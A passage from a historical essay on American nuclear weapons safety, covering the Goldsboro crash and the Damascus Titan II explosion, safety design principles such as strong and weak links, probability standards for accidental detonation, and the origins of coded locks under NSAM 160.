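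The other possibility was that the crash itself would arm the switch or send current around it. There is no useful estimate of how likely this was, so any figure for the chance of an explosion, such as one in ten or one in a thousand, is a guess. Both switches at Goldsboro stayed on safe until the bombs landed, but by the method applied earlier to the 32 accidents, two successes are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78 percent. Jones called a short circuit credible, but that is an engineer's judgment, not a probability.

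It therefore seems fair to credit design and discipline for the switch staying on safe, since the crew had left it there and the fall could not move it. It was luck that no stray current flowed at the wrong moment, at least in the sense that nobody had arranged this or knew how likely it was. Design deserves full credit for a barrier only if engineers can explain why it would hold again in a similar crash. In 1961 they could explain why a fall would not arm the switch, but not why damaged wiring would not produce stray current. Later safety standards required weapons to stay safe in these conditions.

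De Montmollin and Hoagland wanted a modification known as Alt 197, which replaced the arm/safe switch with one that also kept the low-voltage battery from firing while the switch was on safe. A bomb with this modification would have had no electrical power if it fell out of an aircraft. Officials had approved Alt 197 in January 1960, a year before the crash, and kits for the Air Force to install were already in the supply system, but neither Goldsboro bomb had one. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that safety modifications reached the weapons promptly. After the accident, the unmodified bombs were taken off deployment and stored until the work was done. The civilian engineers had seen the weakness in advance, and the armed forces acted quickly once it was undeniable, but for a year SAC could fly bombs over the United States without a safety improvement that had already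 been approved.

Seven weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with two Mark 39 bombs that did have the modification. Their switches were on safe, and neither bomb exploded. The new switch was supposed to keep the low-voltage battery from firing, but the battery in one bomb fired anyway. The Defense Atomic Support Agency suspected that the impact had set off the bomb's generator and that a short circuit in a damaged cable had carried the pulse around the switch. This happened only when the bomb hit the ground, and it started only the first of the two batteries, but it was close to the kind of fault that Jones would call credible eight years later.

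## What the Damascus missile explosion showed

The accident near Damascus, Arkansas, on 18 and 19 September 1980 is a better test than Goldsboro of how the institution handled an accident in progress. The Goldsboro bombs reached the ground within minutes, and nobody could intervene. At Damascus, about eight and a half hours passed between the first mistake and the explosion, so officers and engineers in four states had time to discuss the accident by telephone.

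### An old missile with a bad record

The Titan II was a 103-foot intercontinental missile. Its nine-megaton thermonuclear warhead, the W53, was the most powerful on any American missile. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Explosive era* (2015), the Air Force had 54 Titan IIs, 18 of them in Arkansas, and crews could launch one in less than a minute because it stood in its silo already fueled. Launching that quickly required keeping almost 250,000 pounds of liquid fuel and oxidizer, which ignite on contact, in thin-skinned tanks beneath the warhead for years.

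The Titan Missile Museum's *Titan II History* says the Air Force planned to deploy the missile for ten years. By 1980 it had been in service for 17. Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, says in PBS Wisconsin's *Command and Control* (2017), a documentary based on Schlosser's book, the missiles had become old and more prone to accidents. The government kept them partly to trade away in arms negotiations with the Soviet Union.

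The Damascus explosion came after several warnings. In 1965 a fire in an Arkansas silo killed 53 workers. The missile in that silo survived and later exploded near Damascus, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*. In January 1978 an overheated trailer at the Damascus silo leaked a 3,000-foot-long cloud of oxidizer across a highway. That August, a leak of nearly 14,000 gallons near Rock, Kansas, killed two people and injured more than 20. A television reporter in the PBS film says the Titan II's only victims up to then had been Americans.

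### The socket

On 18 September the four-person launch crew at Damascus found slightly low pressure in the second-stage oxidizer tank. The base sent a repair team that had just finished another job, and a part had to follow by helicopter. The repairmen had been on duty for about 11½ hours when they entered the silo at around 6 p.m. One of them, 21-year-old David Powell, realized on the way in that he had left the torque wrench in the truck. A recent change to the checklist required the wrench, but he had done the job with a ratchet for three years, so he used one again. The socket would not snap securely onto the ratchet. As Powell lifted it, the socket fell off, bounced on the platform and dropped through a gap.

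The best available figures come from the National Park Service's *Titan II ICBM Launch Complex 374-7 Site* (2000), which draws on the missile wing's histories but misdates the accident by two days. It gives 6:35 p.m. as the time the socket was dropped. The socket weighed 8.75 pounds and fell about 66 feet in two seconds, reaching about 45 miles an hour. It then bounced off the missile's mount and punctured the first-stage fuel tank.

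Powell radioed that he saw a milky white cloud. He says he avoided the word "fuel" so as not to alarm the missile commander. The crew saw warning lights and falling pressure, and when water sprays came on in the silo, they suspected a fire. They worked through their checklists for fuel and oxidizer problems. Rodney Holder, one of the crew, says the repairmen didn't tell them about the socket and the hole for a good half-hour.

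By then the danger was fairly clear. If the draining tank collapsed, the rest of the missile would fall, and the oxidizer would mix with the fuel. The oxidizer tank could also burst as its contents warmed and expanded. Even if both tanks held, a spark could ignite the fuel vapor in the silo.

### Decisions from Omaha

Colonel John Moser, who commanded the missile wing at Little Rock, called together a "missile potential hazard team," which met mostly by telephone. It included executives from the manufacturer in Denver and Colonel Ben Scallorn in Louisiana, the Air Force's leading expert on the Titan II. Lieutenant General Lloyd Leavitt made the major decisions from SAC headquarters in Omaha.

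According to The American Scholar, SAC headquarters overruled a proposal to open the silo door and let the vapor out, fearing that an explosion would throw the warhead through the opening. The explosion later threw out both the door and the warhead, but that does not prove the decision was wrong, because the 740-ton door may have kept the warhead from going much farther. There was also very little wind that night, so vented vapor might have settled around the people on the surface.

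Moser's team decided to evacuate the launch crew because nobody knew whether the control center would survive an explosion. Holder and the deputy commander, Lieutenant Childers, asked to stay. The crew encountered vapor when they began to open the blast door, so they closed it and climbed out through an emergency shaft in the dark. They were out by 9 p.m., according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*. The evacuation left nobody inside to read the gauges or open the doors.

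The explosion disturbed the control center so little that a partly full glass of Coca-Cola did not spill. Anyone who had stayed there would probably have survived, provided that the vapor stayed out. Moser could hardly have known this at the time, but at any point in the previous 17 years someone could have studied whether the control center would survive an explosion of its own missile.

Sergeant Jeff Kennedy, one of the wing's best repair team leaders, then arrived by helicopter. He went down the emergency shaft with Powell, told him to wait, and went on alone to read the tank pressures. He came back convinced that they could still save the missile if they moved at once. The launch crew's commander was furious because Kennedy had broken the two-person rule. About 15 minutes later, by Kennedy's account, SAC headquarters took all decisions away from the people at the site.

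Hours later, a plan came from Omaha to send men in to check the pressures again and, if the readings allowed it, vent the tank. They were to use the main entrance, although the crew who could have unlocked it had left. Kennedy asked why they could not use the emergency shaft again, and an officer told him the plan was settled. Moser did not want to send anyone in so late, but he followed orders and asked for volunteers.

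Greg Devlin and Rex Hukle went first, with 30 minutes of air. They cut through a fence, broke open the outer door with a crowbar and started pumping open a 6,000-pound blast door. A vapor meter at the silo's exhaust duct had reached the top of its scale. Scallorn thought it was wrong to continue, but Leavitt ordered the men to go on.

Kennedy and Senior Airman David Livingston took over and opened the blast door. The vapor behind it was so thick that Kennedy could not see bright lights less than ten feet away, so they climbed back to the surface. Kennedy says an order then came to go down and turn on an exhaust fan. Livingston tapped himself on the chest and went. The missile exploded within seconds, at about 3 a.m.

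### The explosion and the warhead

The silo door landed 625 feet away. Officers at the site ordered everyone to leave, and one colonel assumed the two men near the silo were dead. Kennedy, whose leg was broken and had a large hole in it, struggled to a truck and radioed for help. His friends drove past security police who told them to turn back. They took Livingston away in a pickup truck because there was no ambulance. He died later that day, aged 22. The explosion and the rescue injured 21 others.

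The warhead was lying in a ditch, but sources differ on where. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas puts it about 100 feet from the entry gate, while the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette puts it 200 feet from the silo and The American Scholar puts it 200 yards from the silo. The warhead was damaged but basically intact, and its conventional explosive had not detonated. Schlosser reports that a survey detected alpha radiation directly on top of the warhead but nowhere else at the site.

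Moser says that nobody on alert that night knew anything about the warhead. Officers therefore spent more than eight hours deciding what to do about a leaking missile without an expert on its most dangerous part. Sandia's Robert Peurifoy flew in after the explosion, fearing that the warhead might be armed and ready to fire. He learned only after landing that it had no source of electrical power, which made the risk of a nuclear detonation "approximately zero."

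Air Force Secretary Hans Mark went further, saying that even a worse fire was more likely to interrupt the sequence leading to a nuclear explosion than to complete it, according to *N-warhead blown clear*, a news report from that week. This was probably true of most fires, but Sandia had warned about the exceptions for years. The W53 was the missile version of the B53, a bomb on Sandia's list of urgent concerns.

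The designers still deserve credit, because the warhead went through an explosion that wrecked the silo without detonating or scattering radioactive material. Engineers also had a physical explanation for why it did not detonate, which was that there was no power to fire the detonators. At Goldsboro, they could not explain why damaged wiring had failed to arm the bomb. It is less clear why the conventional explosive at Damascus did not go off. Because it didn't, the accident did not test whether the warhead was one-point safe.

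### Who knew and who decided

Moser had been in the job for about three months and had no previous experience with the Titan or training on it. He describes Leavitt as a dedicated and courageous pilot who, as far as he knew, had no background in missiles. Decisions went to whoever had the highest rank, and the people who knew the missile best, such as Scallorn and Kennedy, could only advise or volunteer. Under high reliability theory, they would have made the decisions.

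SAC usually relied on checklists in place of personal knowledge. Childers says his crew did everything by checklist and trusted that this would take care of them. The checklists were less useful once there was a hole in the tank. Ken Grunewald, a former Titan commander who was in SAC's command center that night, says the center had no checklist for the situation either, and Moser calls the response "a seat-of-the-pants operation." This omission is hard to excuse, even though no emergency plan can cover everything, because Titan IIs had leaked many times and a dropped tool is an ordinary maintenance accident.

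Damascus does not fit Perrow's case for central command very well, because there was time to confer after the socket fell. The organization used most of that time conferring and took hours to reach a decision, while more fuel leaked into the silo. This delay was more of a problem than the speed of events.

This does not mean that the people at the site should have been in charge. Kennedy's preferred plan also meant sending men into a silo full of fuel vapor, and it might only have caused the explosion sooner. He and his friends badly wanted to save the missile, so arguably someone more detached needed to weigh it against their lives. The stronger criticism of Leavitt is that he weighed them badly. By the early morning the crew was out, the missile was probably lost, and the meter could not measure how much vapor there was. Leaving the silo alone, as Moser wanted, might not have prevented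 the explosion, but Livingston would not have been close to the silo when it happened.

Most of this evidence comes from people whom SAC had overruled, in a film that has no interview with Leavitt. They were speaking more than 30 years later and may remember their doubts as firmer than they were. Even so, men of quite different ranks agree on the main points.

### What people outside were told

During the January 1978 leak at the same silo, the hazard team asked the sheriff's department to block the highway and evacuate people as soon as a helicopter crew confirmed the cloud. In 1980, guards at the fence assured Sheriff Gus Anglin that everything was under control. Air Force security police began evacuating residents at about 10 p.m., roughly three and a half hours after the puncture. Time's *Nation* reported that officials urged all 1,400 people within five miles to flee. Anglin, who did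 not get the information he wanted, eventually told everyone to leave. When a reporter asked whether the Air Force had told him much, he said they "haven't told me a darned thing." One farmer drove back towards his cows at 3 a.m. and was less than two miles from the silo when it exploded.

Unofficial channels were more informative. An airman telephoned an aide to Senator David Pryor early in the evening to warn that the missile was going to explode. After the explosion, local people found the Air Force's radio frequencies, heard searchers say they could not find "the unit," and worked out that a warhead was missing. Officers would neither confirm nor deny that the missile had carried one, even to Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in Arkansas for a political meeting and had to telephone Brown to find out.

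Brown later said on television that the warhead had never been outside the Air Force's security control, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No danger from Titan warhead seen by US Defense Department*. This overstated the Air Force's control, since there was a period when it had ordered its own people to leave and did not know where the warhead was.

The secrecy also hampered the government's own experts. A group at the Livermore laboratory could predict where the wind would carry radioactive material. Sullivan (1980), in *A Review of ARAC's Involvement in the Titan II Missile Accident*, reports that the first call to Livermore came more than two hours after the explosion, almost 11 hours after the socket fell. Information about the nuclear material was "very scant to non-existent." The silo's exact location was classified, so callers on ordinary telephone lines had to either break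 security rules or be vague. The first coordinates the group received were wrong.

The missing details mattered because the winds near the ground and higher up blew in opposite directions. Material released at the surface would have drifted southwest, while a cloud lifted by the fireball would have gone northeast. The group produced its first computer estimates at 1:30 p.m., ten and a half hours after the explosion. Nobody had given it a telephone number or fax location near the site, and Sullivan concluded that if nuclear material had escaped, the results could not have reached the scene in any useful way.

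### Human error

Two Air Force boards, one with 40 members, investigated the explosion. Both blamed human error and praised the silo and the warhead. An independent committee appointed by Mark reported in January 1981 that human error had caused every fatal accident at a Titan II site, and called the system reliable "but unforgiving." In its findings, as printed in *Aviation Week* on February 2, 1981, the panel described the missile as "safe and supportable" and in good physical condition.

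Powell did make a mistake, and he has never denied it. But calling the system "unforgiving" concedes much of what the critics say. Technicians will sometimes drop tools, and a system in which a dropped socket can destroy the missile has a design problem as well as a personnel problem. The investigators of the 1965 fire had recognized this when they attributed that accident to a welder's error but also cited poor ventilation, an elevator without its own power supply and a lack of other exits.

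The Air Force punished Powell for dereliction of duty because he had used the ratchet. Kennedy received a letter of reprimand for going down alone, although he had brought back the only direct pressure readings taken after the evacuation. He strongly disputed the Air Force's claim that nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan. Who gave the order mattered because, according to The American Scholar, the fan switch made the spark that set off the vapor.

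Blame also reached above the lowest ranks, and Moser lost his command that November. In May 1981 the Air Force gave six men, including Kennedy and Livingston, the Airman's Medal for heroism. Kennedy also received a reprimand for his actions on the night of the explosion. Leavitt apparently received no penalty for his decisions.

This treatment probably made the next accident harder to manage. Powell had been afraid to say "fuel" over the radio even before anyone had punished him. Plumb, working beside him, compared it to a child not wanting to tell his parents what he had done. A veteran in the PBS film recalls an old motto, "to err was human, to forgive wasn't SAC policy." After the reprimands, a young repairman had even more reason to keep quiet.

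A congressional inquiry also judged the missile essentially reliable, but it recommended better communication with local officials and a change to the rule against confirming that a warhead was present. In October 1981 President Reagan announced that the Titan II would be retired as part of a program to modernize the nuclear forces. The last one came off alert in Arkansas in 1987, so crews kept working around fueled missiles for more than six years after the accident.

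## Whether redesign made accidental detonation unlikely

After the Damascus accident, engineers could explain that there had been no nuclear explosion because the warhead had no electrical power. By then, Sandia had spent more than a decade trying to design weapons that would allow an equally simple explanation after any accident.

### One-point safety

The oldest of these safeguards concerns the explosive around the core. A weapon is one-point safe if setting off its explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), written with help from the two physics laboratories, defined a significant yield as anything above the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive, which is less than a millionth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

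Some weapons were one-point safe through the design of the core and explosive alone. Others relied on a mechanical device that blocked a nuclear yield until a motor moved it. Keeping electricity away from the detonators was no longer enough to make those weapons safe, as noted in the 1961 report. If the device moved too early, a fire that set off the explosive at one point could cause a nuclear explosion.

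The device could also fail to move. Stevens recounts that a Livermore physicist designed the first one in a hurry, with a spring-wound motor, and that engineers tested it in ordinary air. The weapon's interior had no oxygen, which changed the sliding metal surfaces, and the motor was no longer strong enough to turn the mechanism. Routine checks of the stockpile found the fault. The repair was expensive, and the Navy held it against the designers for some time. A core that is one-point safe by itself has no moving part that can stick, and by 1967 Sandia's design guidelines called for such cores.

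One-point safety offers no protection in a case like Goldsboro, so designers also had to keep the firing system from working by accident.

### Switches that sense flight

In July 1957 Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, asked the AEC how it could make nuclear weapons safer. Carl Carlson of Sandia, who wrote most of the answer, started with past accidents. He found little data on them and nobody who understood exactly what had happened. He concluded that the best opportunities lay in the electrical system. Livermore was promoting mechanical devices at the time, and the laboratories took about a year to agree on a final text.

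One of the electrical improvements was the environmental sensing device, a switch that closes only when it senses conditions of normal use, such as the sustained acceleration of a rocket launch. Until then it keeps the arming circuit open, even if someone sends the other signals by mistake.

Sandia first wanted the device in one missile warhead to respond when the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. An Army officer objected that it might interfere with the Army's own fuzing equipment at the critical moment. Stevens, Peurifoy and a colleague had no time to argue, so they turned the device around so it would respond to the launch instead. The Air Force's safety study group endorsed the idea, but the Army never accepted that it needed such devices.

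A sensing device works well for a missile because a fire in a silo does not reproduce the conditions of a launch. It is less useful for a bomb, which may fall from a broken aircraft much as it would in a deliberate drop.

### One in a hundred million

Carlson's 1959 study put the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in a hundred million, according to the National Security Archive. If he meant this as a risk per weapon, the 12,305 weapons in the stockpile that summer had a combined risk of about one in 8,000.

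Carlson's figure left out human error, and because it covered only "spontaneous" detonation, it also left out crashes and fires. Sandia Corporation's 1961 report listed four separate hazards: equipment that fails by itself, equipment that fails because of its surroundings, human accidents, and deliberate unauthorized acts. The report rated the first, the only one Carlson's figure covered, as extremely unlikely compared with the others. It described the chance that an accident's surroundings would set off a weapon as relatively small, but said this could "never be assumed to be negligible." It called human behavior the least understood major factor in nuclear safety.

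Even the first hazard was hard to estimate, because parts that are safe individually can interact unsafely, as the loose nut showed in 1962.

### The Walske standards

By the mid-1960s, the requirements for a new weapon typically limited the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a million, but did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per accident or something else. Carl Walske at the Pentagon realized that if the limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 could carry a combined risk of about one in 100, which would be politically unacceptable. Sandia's engineers told him they had been designing for one in a million per accident.

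On 14 March 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash, Walske issued new standards that set two limits for the time before launch:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime.
- In an abnormal environment, meaning conditions such as fire or impact in which the weapon need not work but must stay safe, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

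According to Brodie's 1987 safety history, the goal was a yearly risk of accidental nuclear detonation no greater than one in a million for the whole stockpile of 10,000 or more weapons, in either kind of environment.

Whether the limits together meet this goal depends on how long weapons last and how often they have accidents. Suppose that 10,000 weapons each last 20 years and that one weapon has an accident each year. In normal conditions, the weapons' combined risk is 10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or one in 100,000 over the 20 years, which is one in two million per year. The accidents add one in a million per year. The total is 1.5 in a million per year, which exceeds the goal by half, although either risk alone would meet it.

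| Assumption | Yearly risk in normal conditions | Yearly risk from accidents | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accident a year, with one weapon | 0.5 in a million | 1 in a million | About 1 in 670,000 |
| Two accidents a year, with four weapons each | 0.5 in a million | 8 in a million | About 1 in 120,000 |
| One accident a year, with a weapon whose real risk is 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in a million | 1,000 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |

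The second row uses the accident rate of 1958 to 1961, the worst years for complete weapons, and as many bombs per crash as at Thule, but the total is still small. In the third row, the chance of at least one accidental nuclear explosion in 40 years would be about 4 percent. More accidents therefore increase the risk much less than weapons that fail to meet the limit do.

Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. He based this on informal talks with the AEC and the laboratories. This suggests that people on both sides thought their designs were already close to the limits, though they had little evidence for it.

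### What fire does to a circuit

Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore branch, had been calling for changes to the laboratory's safety work since 1965. Donald Cotter, then a manager at Sandia, had one of Brumleve's papers recalled and told him to give specific cases. In 1967 Peurifoy himself declined to approve the new version for publication, but Jack Howard, a vice president, sent it to selected reviewers anyway. The next year Howard created a nuclear safety department and put Stevens in charge. Stevens saw this as a bargain in which he would get about six engineers and two years' funding, and the group would either make weapons safer by orders of magnitude or go back to ordinary development work.

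Designers had earlier assumed that melted solder or a short circuit to ground would make a weapon safe. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that they were wrong to rely on the accident itself to produce a safety device from charred insulation or melted solder instead of building one.

From 1969, Stevens's department worked with Sandia's materials specialists to find out what heat did to the parts. They began with simple samples, such as the plastic coatings on copper wire, and in 1971 moved on to circuit boards embedded in protective plastic. Stevens had hoped to produce a handbook for designers on how each material would behave, an aim he later called naive. Plastic is normally an insulator, but heating it without oxygen breaks it down permanently and can leave a char that conducts electricity. By early 1972, the tests had shown that short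 circuits should be expected in every combination of board and plastic tried, within a certain range of temperatures and heating times. A fire could therefore create a path for current that was not in the circuit diagram.

In one test, engineers ran a very high current through the ground circuit of a board from the W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. The board charred, metal splattered across it, and new connections formed between circuits. This was evidence against the idea that a short to ground was harmless. The W72 had just gone into production, and Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the five or so finished warheads, which had not yet been deployed. Sandia then added fuses to the design.

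The department also tried to solve the problem by calculation. In a project called HOTPOINT, it analyzed the circuit diagram of an imaginary electric stove, which was about as complicated as the switching in an early nuclear weapon but was not secret. The circuit had far too many possible failure paths to examine, even on Sandia's fastest scientific computer. Engineers were therefore unlikely to identify every way a hydrogen bomb could fail in a burning aircraft.

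### Strong links and weak links

By the middle of 1969, Stan Spray's group within the department had the idea of designing a few parts whose behavior in a fire they could predict, instead of trying to predict how the whole weapon would behave. This became enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), which has three principles.

Isolation means enclosing the parts essential for a nuclear explosion in a barrier that stray energy cannot cross. Engineers call the protected space the exclusion region. Wiring outside it can char and short-circuit in any way without causing a nuclear explosion, as long as no dangerous current gets in.

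A completely sealed weapon would be safe but unusable, so the barrier needs an opening. A rugged mechanical switch called the strong link blocks this path to the detonators until the weapon is meant to be used.

Incompatibility means that an accident should not be able to reproduce whatever opens the gate. The older switches, like the one at Goldsboro, did not meet this test. Donnell counts 25 times between 1961 and 1981 when they operated inadvertently because of faulty equipment or human error. A strong link responds only to a unique signal, a coded pattern that often has 24 steps, each with two possible forms. If the steps came at random, the chance of getting the right pattern would be 1/2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Most strong links also allow only one attempt and lock after a wrong step.

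Electrical noise in a damaged aircraft is not perfectly random, so engineers choose signal patterns that do not resemble it. According to *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018), they also avoid storing in the equipment the pattern that signals human intent, because a fault might then send it without human action.

A weapon typically has two strong links in series, with different mechanisms and patterns. In the first generation, one responded to a signal of human intent and the other to a signal that the weapon was on its proper trajectory. For a bomb, the human-intent link probably matters more, because a fall from a broken aircraft might look like a proper trajectory.

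Inoperability is meant for accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier, since any switch will eventually melt or break. The weapon therefore also has a weak link, a part essential to detonation that is built to fail permanently before the barrier does. This is often the capacitor that stores the electrical charge for the detonators.

In Donnell's example of a fire, the capacitor, which is the weak link, fails at 300°F, and the strong link fails at 1,100°F. The strong link blocks stray current until it fails, and by then the ruined capacitor can no longer fire the detonators. The weapon is safe regardless of how hot the fire gets or how long it burns, as long as the weak link always fails first.

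The capacitor is only guaranteed to fail before the strong links if they heat up together. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could defeat a strong link while the capacitor still worked. The cables from the firing unit to the detonators were another weakness, because they had to leave one protected area and enter another. An accident that exposed them might bypass the strong links.

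Engineers dealt with both problems in the second generation, about ten years later. Livermore developed a strong link at the detonator, which kept a small explosive pellet out of line with the main charge. The pellet also served as the weak link in a fire. Sandia replaced electrical contacts, which a high voltage might jump across, with a magnetic coupling. These changes show that the first version of ENDS was less safe than its principles suggested, and that engineers kept looking for its flaws.

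One of Perrow's objections to safeguards is that each new part can interact with all the others. ENDS addresses this by reducing the number of parts that have to work in an accident, even though it adds parts. The rest of the weapon can fail in any combination without causing a nuclear detonation, provided the barrier holds long enough.

### An explosive that is harder to set off

Strong and weak links keep stray electricity from firing the detonators, but they do not stop a crash from setting off the explosive directly and scattering plutonium.

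Between 1968 and 1970, Sandia and Los Alamos studied a bomb with a hard, insulated case that would let it survive the worst accidents. The case would have made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would want it. In April 1972, a joint group from the two laboratories recommended that a planned high-yield bomb instead use an insensitive high explosive, perhaps one based on the compound TATB. This kind of explosive is much harder to set off by fire or impact.

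The main purpose of insensitive high explosive was to prevent contamination, but it should also make a nuclear explosion less likely. If the explosive does not go off in a crash, safety does not depend on the weapon being one-point safe. The laboratories could not simply substitute it for the explosive in existing bombs, and most of the stockpile still lacked it in 1990.

### The weapons already in service

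Spray and his colleague Jay Grear devised the method for the joint stockpile study that followed the Fowler letter. In 1975 and 1976, teams from the armed forces and the laboratories rated how each weapon's parts would respond to various accidents, and ranked the accidents by severity and likelihood.

The study could not establish how unsafe the weapons were in some abnormal environments. This was true of every weapon, according to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's history, so one possible conclusion was that the government should replace the entire stockpile. Officials preferred gradual improvement, and Sandia's experts responded with their list of four weapons that needed "time urgent" attention.

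Nobody could show that the older weapons met the Walske standards, which required a risk of no more than one in a million. Some of them may still have been quite safe in most accidents, since an unknown risk is not necessarily a large one. But officials acted as if critics had to prove that the weapons were dangerous. If they had required the designers to prove that the weapons were safe, as one would for an airliner, the older ones would have failed.

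The stockpile changed slowly. Sandia had developed ENDS by 1972, and it soon became standard for new designs, but the first weapons with it did not enter service until 1977. In the mid-1980s Brodie still considered the same four systems a concern. In about 1990 slightly more than half the stockpile had ENDS. According to Plummer and Greenwood, the oldest weapons remaining in 1998 still had no strong links that required a unique signal.

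Official resistance, plain in the W69 case, explains only part of this delay. The older firing systems had no room for strong links, so engineers had to shrink other parts first. Replacing the weapons also became harder after the Cold War, when the government canceled the new designs in development and ended underground testing, and the physics laboratories declined to certify weapons with substantial changes to their nuclear parts. The Pentagon's preference for replacing weapons over refitting them therefore worked out badly for those that outlasted their planned successors.

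The Los Alamos Study Group argued after the Cold War that the risk of accidents had already fallen by orders of magnitude, that further improvements would bring little for their cost, and that replacing weapons without testing the new ones would make them less reliable. It is probably right about the fall in risk, but redesign was only part of the reason. The yearly risk is roughly the number of weapons in accidents multiplied by the chance that each one detonates. Ending airborne alert in 1968 and bomber alert in 1991 reduced the number of weapons in accidents, both old and new. The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) design reduced the chance of detonation, but only for the weapons that had it.

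### Whether anyone can prove one in a million

Sandia still calculates a one-in-a-million chance of detonation per accident by multiplying the failure rates of two independent safety subsystems. Under normal conditions, a third subsystem lowers the figure to one in a billion.

Brewer, a safety assessor at Sandia, says that testing cannot prove these numbers. About 700 tests without a failure would show with 50 percent confidence that one subsystem meets its limit of one in a thousand in one set of conditions. That is weak evidence, since a subsystem that failed exactly once in a thousand times would pass all 700 tests about half the time. A different combination of fire and impact would require another 700 tests. Testing directly for one in a million, at the same confidence, would take almost 700,000 tests. Brewer therefore says that Sandia "asserts" that a weapon meets its requirements,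 based on engineering design, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment.

Stevens had begun to distrust probability estimates much earlier. Military contractors were producing elaborate diagrams of possible failures, with total probabilities as low as one in a hundred billion, which no data could support. He and Don Gregson, his counterpart at Livermore, agreed that Sandia would not include probabilities in its safety analyses. Stevens wanted engineers to put the safety parts on a table, say how each would behave in an accident, and invite skeptics to prove them wrong.

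Claims of this kind rest on physical first principles, such as a material's melting point. If the weak link contains a material that melts at a low temperature, engineers need only a modest number of tests to confirm that it fails when it should, and the melting point gives them a reason to expect the same result next time.

But physical principles do not give a probability. A factory can make a part incorrectly, and a crash can separate two parts that were meant to heat up together. Most of the remaining risk probably comes from such cases, and there is no reason to think that their probabilities add up to exactly one in a million. The subsystems may also fail together. Designers try to prevent this by using different materials, forms of energy and even design teams, but Brewer warns that they may be tempted to rely too much on the subsystems being independent without a sufficient technical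 basis. One-point safety also does not cover an accident that sets off the explosive at several points at once. Donnell notes that in 2011 there was still no design requirement for such an accident, although designers had to evaluate the possibility.

Because safety assessments depend so much on judgment, the assessors' independence matters. Sandia's safety assessors now have their own funding and report directly to its senior management. Their independence was less clear at the beginning. Spray's group both invented and promoted ENDS, and Stevens notes that nobody in his department had the job of certifying that a weapon was safe.

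ENDS very likely made a nuclear detonation much less probable in any given accident, because it blocked the failures engineers had found in burnt circuit boards and in switches that turned at 28 volts. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Accidents have not helped to measure it, because all but one of the 32 on the official list happened before ENDS existed, and the exception, at Damascus, involved an older warhead without it.

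## Whether locks and two-person control prevented unauthorized use

A strong link keeps a fire or a short circuit from arming a weapon, but it does not stop a person who can send the right signal. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group reviewed a new missile warhead and recorded that a knowledgeable person could deliberately detonate it, as was true of every other warhead the group had examined. Stevens, who briefed the group, quotes its conclusion that physical security was the main deterrent. In June 1960 the Defense Department began to require "positive measures" against deliberate arming or launching without orders, but these could be procedures or hardware.

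### American weapons on allied bases

In 1960 the United States began to deploy its weapons more widely among its NATO allies. The allies supplied aircraft and missiles, and Americans kept custody of the warheads, as American law required until war began. Some of these aircraft, typically four in each squadron, stood on quick-reaction alert with American bombs. Only a few American guards then stood between an allied crew and a complete weapon.

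Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in November and December 1960 and returned critical of the arrangements. The committee came to regard American custody of the weapons as little more than nominal. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, its scientific adviser on the trip, had recently seen something at Sandia that might help.

Sandia had been looking for a way to protect demolition charges, which soldiers place by hand. Because these charges never fly, a switch that senses flight would not work in them. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had therefore invented a small switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The series had to be one that would not occur by accident, but it did not have to be secret. Agnew realized that if it were secret, the switch would also work as a lock.

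The committee's members recommended electronic devices to the president. Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, later told General Lyman Lemnitzer at a committee hearing that the committee had been interested in such a device since 1960, when it asked Agnew and Livermore's John Foster to look into it. In an October 1958 study of accidental and unauthorized detonation, Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation had already suggested a lock sealed inside the warhead.

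Three top-secret committees studied the options in 1961 and early 1962. Some of their studies recommended no hardware because security measures were enough. But Sandia Corporation pointed out in its October 1961 report that existing procedures dealt mainly with mistakes and might work less well against a person or group who wanted to set off a weapon. It urged serious consideration of coded switches for every weapon on ready alert or deployed with foreign forces.

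### Memorandum 160

On 1 May 1962, officials told senior members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Kennedy had decided to resume sending weapons to non-American NATO forces, according to the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). On 6 June, he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the order and the memo in which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave the advice that led to it.

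Wiesner listed four things that a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

- protecting weapons against a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in combat or at times of high tension
- making weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them

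He thought existing safeguards had at least partly met the first aim. The last aim could not yet be met because it required a weapon that would destroy itself when someone tampered with it, and nobody had developed one. He left the legal question to others. He argued for acting at once on the grounds that the available equipment, though it left "something to be desired," would probably give decisive protection against a disturbed individual and would deter military units from acting on their own.

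He gave Kennedy five options, each broader than the one before.

| Weapons to receive locks | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
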